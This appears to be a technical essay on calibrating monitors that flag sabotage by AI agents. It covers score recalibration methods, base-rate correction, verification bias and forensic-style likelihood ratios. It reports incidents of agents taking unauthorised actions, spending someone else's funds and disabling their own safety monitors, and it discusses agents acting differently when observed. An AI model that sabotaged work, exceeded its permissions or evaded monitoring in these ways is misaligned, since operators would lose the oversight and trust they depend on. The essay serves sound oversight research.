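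Reasoning before the verdict makes token probabilities harder to interpret. If a monitor has already written that the run is sabotage, it will almost certainly answer "yes" next, even if the reasoning was doubtful. Michael and colleagues cited this as a reason not to rely on token probabilities in their tests. Asking repeatedly doesn't necessarily help. Tian and colleagues asked each judge ten times and used the share of votes for the winning answer as the judge's confidence. GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 47.1% with this method, 45.1% with token probabilities and 39.3% with stated confidence.

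A score can be better calibrated but rank cases worse. When Hu sorted each model's decisions by confidence, token probabilities separated right decisions from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for all six models. An operator with enough labelled cases should usually choose the score that ranks better, because recalibration can correct its probabilities. But token probabilities aren't always available. Hu could not get them for GPT-5.4-mini, and *Auditing the Judge* describes a commercial service that returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens.

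### From harmful text to sabotage

None of these studies measured probabilities of sabotage. Liu and colleagues, *Safety Reconstructed* and Hu tested judgements of harmful or offensive content. Tian and colleagues tested whether judges could pick the correct answer, and Michael and colleagues used mostly factual and reasoning questions.

Sabotage monitors will probably also bunch their probabilities at round numbers, because the bunching comes from the way models write numbers and appears in very different tasks, including when Bista and colleagues asked models for the probability of phishing. Monitors will probably be overconfident on difficult cases too, such as a long transcript with a well-hidden flaw. Overconfidence makes the probability of sabotage too low when the monitor's verdict is "benign" and too high when it is "sabotage", so we can't predict from this whether a monitor's probabilities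 will be too high or too low.

The sizes of the errors are unlikely to carry over to sabotage monitoring. Harmful text is visible to the model, but a saboteur may hide the relevant act among hundreds of harmless ones. Sabotage also depends on intent, which a transcript may not reveal. And probabilities calibrated on a test where half the examples are harmful would still need correcting for the much lower base rate of sabotage.

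One part of Michael and colleagues' study resembles monitoring more closely. Models read answers written by others, about half of them false, and gave probabilities that each was correct, which were too high on average. A monitor that had the same bias in favor of agents would understate the chance of sabotage.

### Three ways to correct the probabilities

An operator can learn a function that converts the monitor's scores into better probabilities without changing the monitor. The three standard methods all start with scores for runs that reviewers have confirmed as sabotage or benign. The operator should not have used these runs to build the monitor, because the monitor would perform better on them than on new runs.

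Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, the temperature T. For a score p between 0 and 1,

1. calculate the log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p));
2. divide z by T;
3. convert the result back to a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)).

The operator chooses the T that gives the lowest average value of −log(q) on the labelled cases, where q is the probability given to what actually happened. Setting T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. Similarly, 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.01 becomes 0.09, while 0.5 stays the same.

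A temperature above 1 lowers high scores and raises low ones. This suits a test with equal numbers of sabotaged and harmless runs, but when sabotage is rare, raising the scores of thousands of harmless runs from 1% to 9% could make calibration much worse.

Platt scaling adds a second number, so it can lower all the scores together:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))).

The operator chooses a and b in the same way as T. With a = 0.5 and b = −3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.33, 0.9 becomes 0.13 and 0.01 becomes 0.005. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the method works best when the scores of both classes follow normal curves with the same spread. It can perform poorly when one class is much rarer than the other and the spreads differ.

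Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It finds the probabilities that fit the labelled cases best, in squared error, while never falling as the score rises. The procedure is:

1. sort the labelled runs by score and give each sabotage run a 1 and each benign run a 0;
2. wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two and give both their average;
3. repeat, averaging whole groups where necessary, until the values never fall.

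If five runs in order of score have the values 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, the middle three merge and the result is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1. In the judge's table above, the 40–60% and 60–80% groups would merge, because A was better less often in the higher group. If the groups were the same size, both would get about 50%.

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores exactly, and so does Platt scaling when a is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two runs, but it creates ties, which can change the AUROC and leave fewer usable thresholds. It also overfits easily. In the example with five runs, the lowest score gets a probability of 0 and the highest gets 1, each based on a single run. The scikit-learn documentation suggests using isotonic regression only with more than about 1,000 cases.

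These methods can work very well when suitable labelled cases are available. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of four models, which reduced their ECE from 16–27% to 0.5–3.2%. Hu fitted a temperature for each general-purpose model on half of the items, which reduced ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and a temperature of 9.0 turns a confidence of 99% into about 62%.

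*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead trained a linear probe on judges' activations to minimise the Brier score. The probe was better calibrated than the other methods in the paper's tests, but it also needs labelled cases, and the operator must have access to the activations.

### Why the labelled cases must resemble real work

Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on one dataset, XSTest, and applied them to the others. Llama-Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but its average over all seven sets of prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. WildGuard's average fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's ECE on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made temperature scaling popular, assumed that the labelled cases and the later ones come from the same distribution.

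Liu and colleagues also tried two corrections that need no labels. Contextual calibration gives the guard model a blank input and treats its answer as bias. Llama-Guard3 gave a single space a 90.5% probability of being safe, so the correction divides the "safe" probability of every later input by 0.905 and the "unsafe" probability by 0.095, then rescales both to add up to 1. This raises a 30% probability of being unsafe to 80%. Batch calibration instead divides by the average probabilities over a batch of real inputs.

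Contextual calibration reduced Llama-Guard2's average expected calibration error on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0%, but raised it on responses from 23.2% to 30.2%. It also raised MD-Judge's error on responses from 11.4% to 33.3%. Batch calibration raised most of the average errors on prompts.

Contextual calibration and batch calibration would be especially unsuitable when sabotage is rare. Contextual calibration assigns a 50% probability of sabotage to a blank transcript, and batch calibration assigns 50% to a run whose score equals the batch average. If a monitor correctly gave almost every run a very low probability, either correction would make those probabilities far too high.

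An operator with only benign runs can't use the three standard methods either. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if a classifier makes no mistakes on the labelled cases, the best temperature is zero, which pushes every probability to 0 or 1. If a monitor scores every benign run below 0.5, temperature scaling will therefore push those scores to 0. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, which stops the method from adding confidence but provides no information about sabotage. With no sabotage in the labelled cases, Platt scaling and isotonic regression also produce a monitor that always gives a probability of 0.

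Labelling a random sample of ordinary work doesn't solve the problem when sabotage is rare. If one run in 10,000 is sabotage, a sample of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing none.

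## Can scores be turned into probabilities when confirmed sabotage is rare?

An operator who can't collect enough examples of sabotage from ordinary work can still calculate the probability of sabotage from three separate measurements: how often benign runs get a given score, how often sabotage runs get it, and the base rate of sabotage. The first two give the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of sabotage before seeing the score by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

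Suppose 40% of sabotage runs and 0.5% of benign runs score 90 or higher, a likelihood ratio of 80. If one run in 10,000 is sabotage, a score in that range raises the odds of sabotage from 1:9,999 to 80:9,999, or a probability of about 0.8%. Benign runs are plentiful, so the operator can measure the 0.5% fairly well. The 40% and the base rate are much harder to estimate.

### Correcting for a lower base rate

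Test sets for monitors often contain far more sabotage than real work does. If a monitor is calibrated on such a set, a standard formula adjusts its probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' rule. For a probability p, a base rate π in the test set and a base rate π′ in real work, the corrected probability is

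p′ = (π′/π)p / [(π′/π)p + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π))(1 − p)].

When half the test runs are sabotage, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is also 9. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

| Calibrated score on a half-sabotage test | Likelihood ratio | Probability if 1 run in 1,000 is sabotage | Probability if 1 run in 10,000 is sabotage |
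|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 91% | 50% |

Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 give almost the same calibration error on the test set, but after the correction they differ by a factor of about ten. To check the 0.999, testers would have to confirm that about one in every thousand runs with that score is benign, so a test set of a few hundred runs is far too small.

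The formula assumes that benign runs and sabotage runs each get the same spread of scores in the test as in real work. Saerens and colleagues call this a natural requirement if testers choose examples only by their class. Testers usually can't choose sabotage examples that way. People design staged cases to look like sabotage, and many real cases come to light because a monitor scored them highly.

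When the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled cases. Their method starts with the test set's base rate, corrects every score, and takes the average corrected probability as the new base rate. It repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data, using a classifier trained on equal numbers of each class. When one class made up 10% of new cases, the method estimated 14.7% on average, compared with 18.1% for an older method that calculates the rate from the share of cases flagged. Correcting the scores with their method raised the classifier's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% it reached with the true rate.

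An estimate that is off by several percentage points would be useless for sabotage, where the base rate may be a hundredth of a percentage point. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the method is guaranteed to find the true rate only if the classifier is completely calibrated, and an operator with few confirmed cases can't establish that.

Even an operator who knows the error rates exactly might not be able to estimate the number of sabotage runs accurately. In the earlier million-run example, with 100 sabotage runs and 10,079 expected flags, chance moves the number of flags up or down by about 200. An estimate based on the flag count alone could plausibly be anything from zero to about 350 sabotage runs. The range would be narrower if some sabotage runs received scores that benign runs almost never reach.

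### A handful of cases

Suppose an operator has ten confirmed cases of sabotage, and eight of them score above the threshold. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 44% to 97%. If the false-positive rate is 1%, a flag has a likelihood ratio between 44 and 97. The two ends of that range differ by about a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the base rate.

Ten cases can support probabilities for two or three wide bands of scores, but not a smooth curve that gives each score from 0 to 100 its own probability. If one of the ten cases scores between 60 and 65, the interval for the share of all sabotage that scores in that band is 0.3% to 45%. If none does, the estimated likelihood ratio is zero, which would mean that a saboteur could never get such a score. Even the 52 real cases behind Anthropic's published miss rate, which weren't sabotage, would leave most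 narrow bands nearly empty.

Benign runs are scarce at the very top of the scale. A run might score above every run in the baseline set, which gives an observed false-positive rate of zero and makes sabotage look certain. The usual way to handle a count of zero is the rule of three. If something never happened in n independent trials, an operator can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/n. This is a shortcut for the earlier calculation, in which finding no sabotage in 299 transcripts supported a limit of 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

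However, this limit is a poor estimate to use in Bayes' rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one newborn in 250,000, and the test was thought to catch 99.9% of cases. Assuming a false-positive rate of zero would make it certain that the girl had the disorder. Using the rule-of-three limit of 3/13,000 gave a probability of only about 2%. Smith and his colleagues combined the data with medical experts' knowledge of the test to estimate a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which raised the probability to 5.3%.

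A cautiously high estimate of the false-positive rate makes the disorder look less likely. The same would happen with a monitor. If a run scores above all 999 baseline runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the false-positive rate. But the average chance that a new benign run would score above all 999 is 1 in 1,000, which is also the run's conformal p-value. Using the upper limit instead would understate the odds of sabotage by a factor of three.

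### Staged sabotage as a stand-in

When confirmed cases are rare, operators can create examples by telling an agent to sabotage its task or by writing sabotage into transcripts of real work. They can produce hundreds this way and know whether each one contains sabotage. But a likelihood ratio estimated from these examples is for staged sabotage, which may look different from real sabotage.

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of staged sabotage but would catch only 20% of real sabotage, because an agent acting on its own is less obvious. With a 1% false-positive rate and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an operator relying on the staged detection rate would put the chance of sabotage at 0.8% for a flagged run and 2 in 100,000 for an unflagged one. The true chances would be 0.2% and 8 in 100,000. Both estimates are off by a factor of four, but neither error would change a decision to read only flagged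 transcripts if reading each one costs $100 and sabotage costs $1 million.

An operator who has never seen a case of sabotage can still use benign runs to put an upper limit on how strongly a flag indicates it. The detection rate can't exceed 100%, so a flag with a 1% false-positive rate has a likelihood ratio of at most 100. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the average probability of sabotage among flagged runs is then at most 1%. Benign runs don't provide a lower limit, because the monitor might miss all real sabotage.

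Forensic scientists also have to substitute experiments for events that nobody recorded. *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) explains to lawyers the approach used by Europe's network of forensic institutes. To judge whether a suspect's DNA got onto a hammer because he used it, an expert looks for experiments with similar surfaces, timing and donors. If there are none, the expert may run some for the case, or can rely on experience but must then explain the basis and limits of the opinion.

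By that standard, staged sabotage should match the real work in tasks, agent, tools and transcript length. The operator should also stage several kinds of sabotage and record the results for each separately. If the monitor catches 80% of planted bugs but only 20% of cases where an agent quietly does poor work, the average is 50% only if the testers wrote equal numbers of each. The range from 20% to 80% better represents the uncertainty, although the catch rate for real sabotage could still fall outside it.

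Some examples fall between staged and real misbehaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that agents took unauthorised actions during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. When an agent misbehaves in a test without being told to, this is probably a better guide to how it acts on its own than sabotage it was told to commit, but the test may still have influenced its behaviour.

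### Checking only the flagged runs

If reviewers read only flagged runs, every case of sabotage they confirm is one the monitor caught, and the detection rate appears to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises because doctors usually give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, to patients who screened positive.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five of those 40 have cancer. Counting only patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The standard correction scales the biopsy results up to each full group, which gives an estimated 50/75 × 100 = 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 5/40 ×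 400 = 50 among the normal ones. By that estimate, the scan detected only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

The correction depends heavily on the few missed cases that are found. In the same example, finding four missed cancers would give a detection rate of 63%, two would give 77%, one 87% and none 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the disease, 10% of all participants had the definitive test, and the AUROC was 0.75. The corrected AUROC estimates mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of about 100 patients who all had the definitive test would have been as precise.

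Sabotage would be far rarer than the disease in that simulation. In the million-run example, suppose reviewers read all 10,079 flagged transcripts and 1,000 random unflagged ones, and find the 80 cases of sabotage that were flagged. They have a 98% chance of finding no sabotage in the unflagged sample, and the corrected detection rate is then 100%. If they find one case there, the correction scales it up to about 990 missed cases, which gives a detection rate of 7%. The true rate is 80%, and this sample can't produce an estimate close to it.

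If reviewers pick runs only by score, the share of reviewed runs in a score band that turn out to be sabotage is still a fair estimate of the share in the whole band. An operator who reviews 2,000 runs scored above 90 and finds 16 cases of sabotage can give such runs a probability of 0.8% without knowing the detection rate or the base rate. The estimate fails if something else also affects which runs get reviewed, such as an employee's complaint or a reviewer's hunch, because the reviewed runs then differ from others with the same score.

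### When stopping the agent hides the answer

A monitor that stops runs before sabotage occurs can remove the evidence needed to check its accuracy. Suppose it watches the first steps of each run and halts any run it gives at least a 30% chance of ending in sabotage. If its probabilities are right, at least 30% of the halted runs would have ended in sabotage, but none do because they were halted. Comparing the probabilities with the recorded outcomes would then make the monitor look far too confident. Retraining it on these records would teach it to assign low probabilities of sabotage to runs with the most dangerous first steps.

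van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, study this problem in medicine. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before doctors start using it and afterwards, it is useless for decisions about treatment. If the decisions had changed what happened to patients, the old probabilities would no longer fit. Their proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a history in which doctors treated either everyone or no one.

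Accuracy after deployment can even hide harm. In another of their examples, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours because a model predicts that they will live longest, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to the treatment. The patients who lose it die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model still ranks patients well. Similarly, if an operator withdraws every highly scored agent and records each case as sabotage without an investigation, the monitor's precision could look perfect because its own flags determined the labels.

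Missing outcomes are a smaller problem for monitors that read completed runs, since the agent has already acted. When a monitor intervenes, the operator can record what the agent attempted and have a reviewer judge it. If the attempt is ambiguous, the operator could let the run continue in an isolated copy of the system. An agent that notices the change might behave differently, so the result only partly replaces the missing outcome.

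### What zero alerts can rule out

A clean record establishes little when the monitor's detection rate is unknown. OpenAI's March 2026 account of the monitor on its internal coding agents is an example. The monitor covered almost all of the agents' coding work, including their reasoning. It read tens of millions of runs in five months, and no real conversation triggered its highest alert level. OpenAI said it had not detected any real sabotage.

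If the total was 30 million runs, then by the rule of three, the rate of runs that trigger a top-level alert is at most 3 in 30 million, or 1 in 10 million. This limit covers only sabotage that the monitor would detect and score at the highest level. If the monitor does that for a share d of sabotage runs, the base rate of sabotage is at most 3/(nd), where n is the total number of runs.

| Share of sabotage that would trigger a top-level alert | Most sabotage runs compatible with zero alerts | Limit on the base rate |
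|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 30 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 300 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If d is zero, there is no limit. OpenAI's tests can show that the monitor catches the kinds of misbehaviour the company's staff thought to stage, so they support a high d only for those kinds.

The rule also treats the runs as independent. If a tendency to sabotage belongs to a particular model, 30 million runs of a few models are more like a few observations than 30 million, and they provide little information about the next model. An operator that upgrades its agents every few months can't simply apply the old limit to the new ones.

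The rule of three gives an upper limit on a risk, which can be far above the best estimate. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its risk at 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and starting from that figure, they estimate the new agent's risk at 0.02%. When no cases have been observed, much of the estimate comes from prior beliefs. Sabotage has no well-measured equivalent of the old agent, so two sensible people could disagree about its base rate by a factor of a hundred.

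### More incidents, but how many are sabotage?

Confirmed cases of agents acting without permission became much more common during 2026. The Romanian business site Financiarul, in *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's public reporting page by mid-October. The earliest dates from January, probably within the five months that the March account covers, though it may not have occurred in the work that the monitor read. Parekh (2026), citing Axios in his newsletter, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

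Calibration needs real transcripts with known answers. These cases could eventually provide them, but for now they are an awkward sample. According to Financiarul, OpenAI published four incidents in October that had happened in June, and it had found three of them only in August or September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of the four critical. A base rate estimated in July from the cases known by then would have left out the three found later. If a monitor helped to find the cases, using them to measure that monitor's detection rate would also be circular.

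Many of the incidents probably aren't sabotage either. In one of the June cases, an agent made a payment with someone else's funds because it needed a purchase to finish its task. That is a serious breach, but the agent seems to have been trying to do its job. In other cases the motive is unknown. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two incidents from October in which OpenAI was still trying to determine whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to avoid monitoring.

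An operator can keep the undecided cases separate and calculate the base rate with and without them. If a million runs include two clear cases of sabotage, eight undecided ones and ninety cases of plain overreach, the known rate of sabotage is between 2 and 10 per million. Counting all the unauthorised cases as sabotage would give a rate of 100 per million, and every probability of sabotage calculated from that rate would be 10 to 50 times too high.

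### Leaving the base rate to the court

Courts also separate what an expert can measure from what someone else must judge. In the approach that Champod and colleagues describe, a forensic expert reports a likelihood ratio for two accounts of events. For instance, the expert might say that a shoe print is about 2,000 times more probable if the suspect's shoe made it than if an unknown shoe did. The expert doesn't say how likely the suspect's shoe is to have made the print, because that also depends on the rest of the evidence.

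The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, leaves that broader judgement to the judge or jury. It asks experts to warn readers against the prosecutor's fallacy, treating a likelihood ratio as the odds that an account is true. An operator would make the same mistake by reading a flag with a likelihood ratio of 100 as a 99% chance of sabotage.

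The expert must also name the alternative, since the likelihood ratio depends on it. Suppose an agent switches off an alert in 20% of sabotage runs, 10% of runs where it is merely overeager, and 0.01% of routine runs. The act is 2,000 times as probable under sabotage as under routine work, but only twice as probable under sabotage as under overeagerness. It is strong evidence that something is wrong, but it barely helps distinguish sabotage from overeagerness. A monitor could therefore report separate ratios for "unauthorised rather than routine" and "sabotage rather than overeager". The Regulator similarly separates what a person did from whether it was a crime, and leaves criminal liability to the court.

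An expert should state the ratio only as precisely as the data allow. The Regulator accepts two significant figures when a large, relevant dataset supports a ratio of 10 or more. With limited data, the expert should give only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times", along with a phrase from a fixed scale. An expert relying on experience alone should give a phrase without a number, and nobody should convert that phrase into a number. Most sabotage estimates would justify an order of magnitude at best, because they depend on staged cases.

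Lund and Iyer (2017) dispute this division of labour. They argue that Bayesian decision theory covers a person's own decisions, not the transfer of a number from an expert to someone else. They also object to reporting a likelihood ratio without describing its uncertainty. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, reply that Lund and Iyer misunderstand the approach. The theoretical dispute matters less for a company that runs its own monitor and makes its own decisions. But the company still needs to state the uncertainty, because a ratio estimated from staged sabotage may be several times too high or too low.

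### Ranges, tables and bands

One option that doesn't require a calibrated probability for each run is to report a range for the likelihood ratio. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* lists this as an accepted form in forensic science, alongside a single number and a verbal statement. If a monitor detected 20% to 80% of staged sabotage, depending on the kind, and its false-positive rate is between 0.5% and 2%, the likelihood ratio of a flag is between 20/2 = 10 and 80/0.5 = 160. This range uses only what the operator has measured, and teams with different base rates can all use it. However, a busy reader may still take "160 times" to mean near certainty.

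Adding several base rates makes that mistake harder:

| Base rate | Probability if the ratio is 10 | Probability if the ratio is 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.16% |

The probabilities in the table differ by a factor of about 1,400, but four of the six lead to the same decision: read the transcript. With the invented costs used earlier, that response has the lowest expected cost for any probability between 0.0125% and 6.6%. The bottom left cell is just below this range, so the operator would do nothing, and the top right cell is above it, which would justify pausing the agent. An operator can therefore decide to read the transcript without settling the base rate, but the case for a pause depends on the highest assumptions.

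For routine work, the operator could turn the table into a few broad bands, each with its own response. Bands suit the evidence when they are wide compared with the uncertainty, as the band for reading is here, and each needs only a few confirmed cases. However, two nearly identical runs on either side of a boundary get different treatment, and people may start to read a label such as "high" as a probability. The operator should recalculate the bands when the base rate or the stakes change.

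The table is probably the best starting point for most operators because it shows the assumption that matters most. When sabotage is this rare, none of these options can justify an accusation based on a monitor's score alone. The operator needs more evidence and has to combine it carefully. Suppose a flag has a likelihood ratio of 40 and a reviewer then finds evidence with a ratio of 1,000. If the two are independent, the combined ratio is 40,000, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the probability of sabotage is 80%. But if the reviewer has only noticed the same command that raised the monitor's score, the flag adds nothing, and the probability is 9%. The Forensic Science Regulator warns experts about this kind of double-counting. Before multiplying the ratios, the operator should find out what the monitor reacted to and whether the reviewer's evidence would still be there without it.
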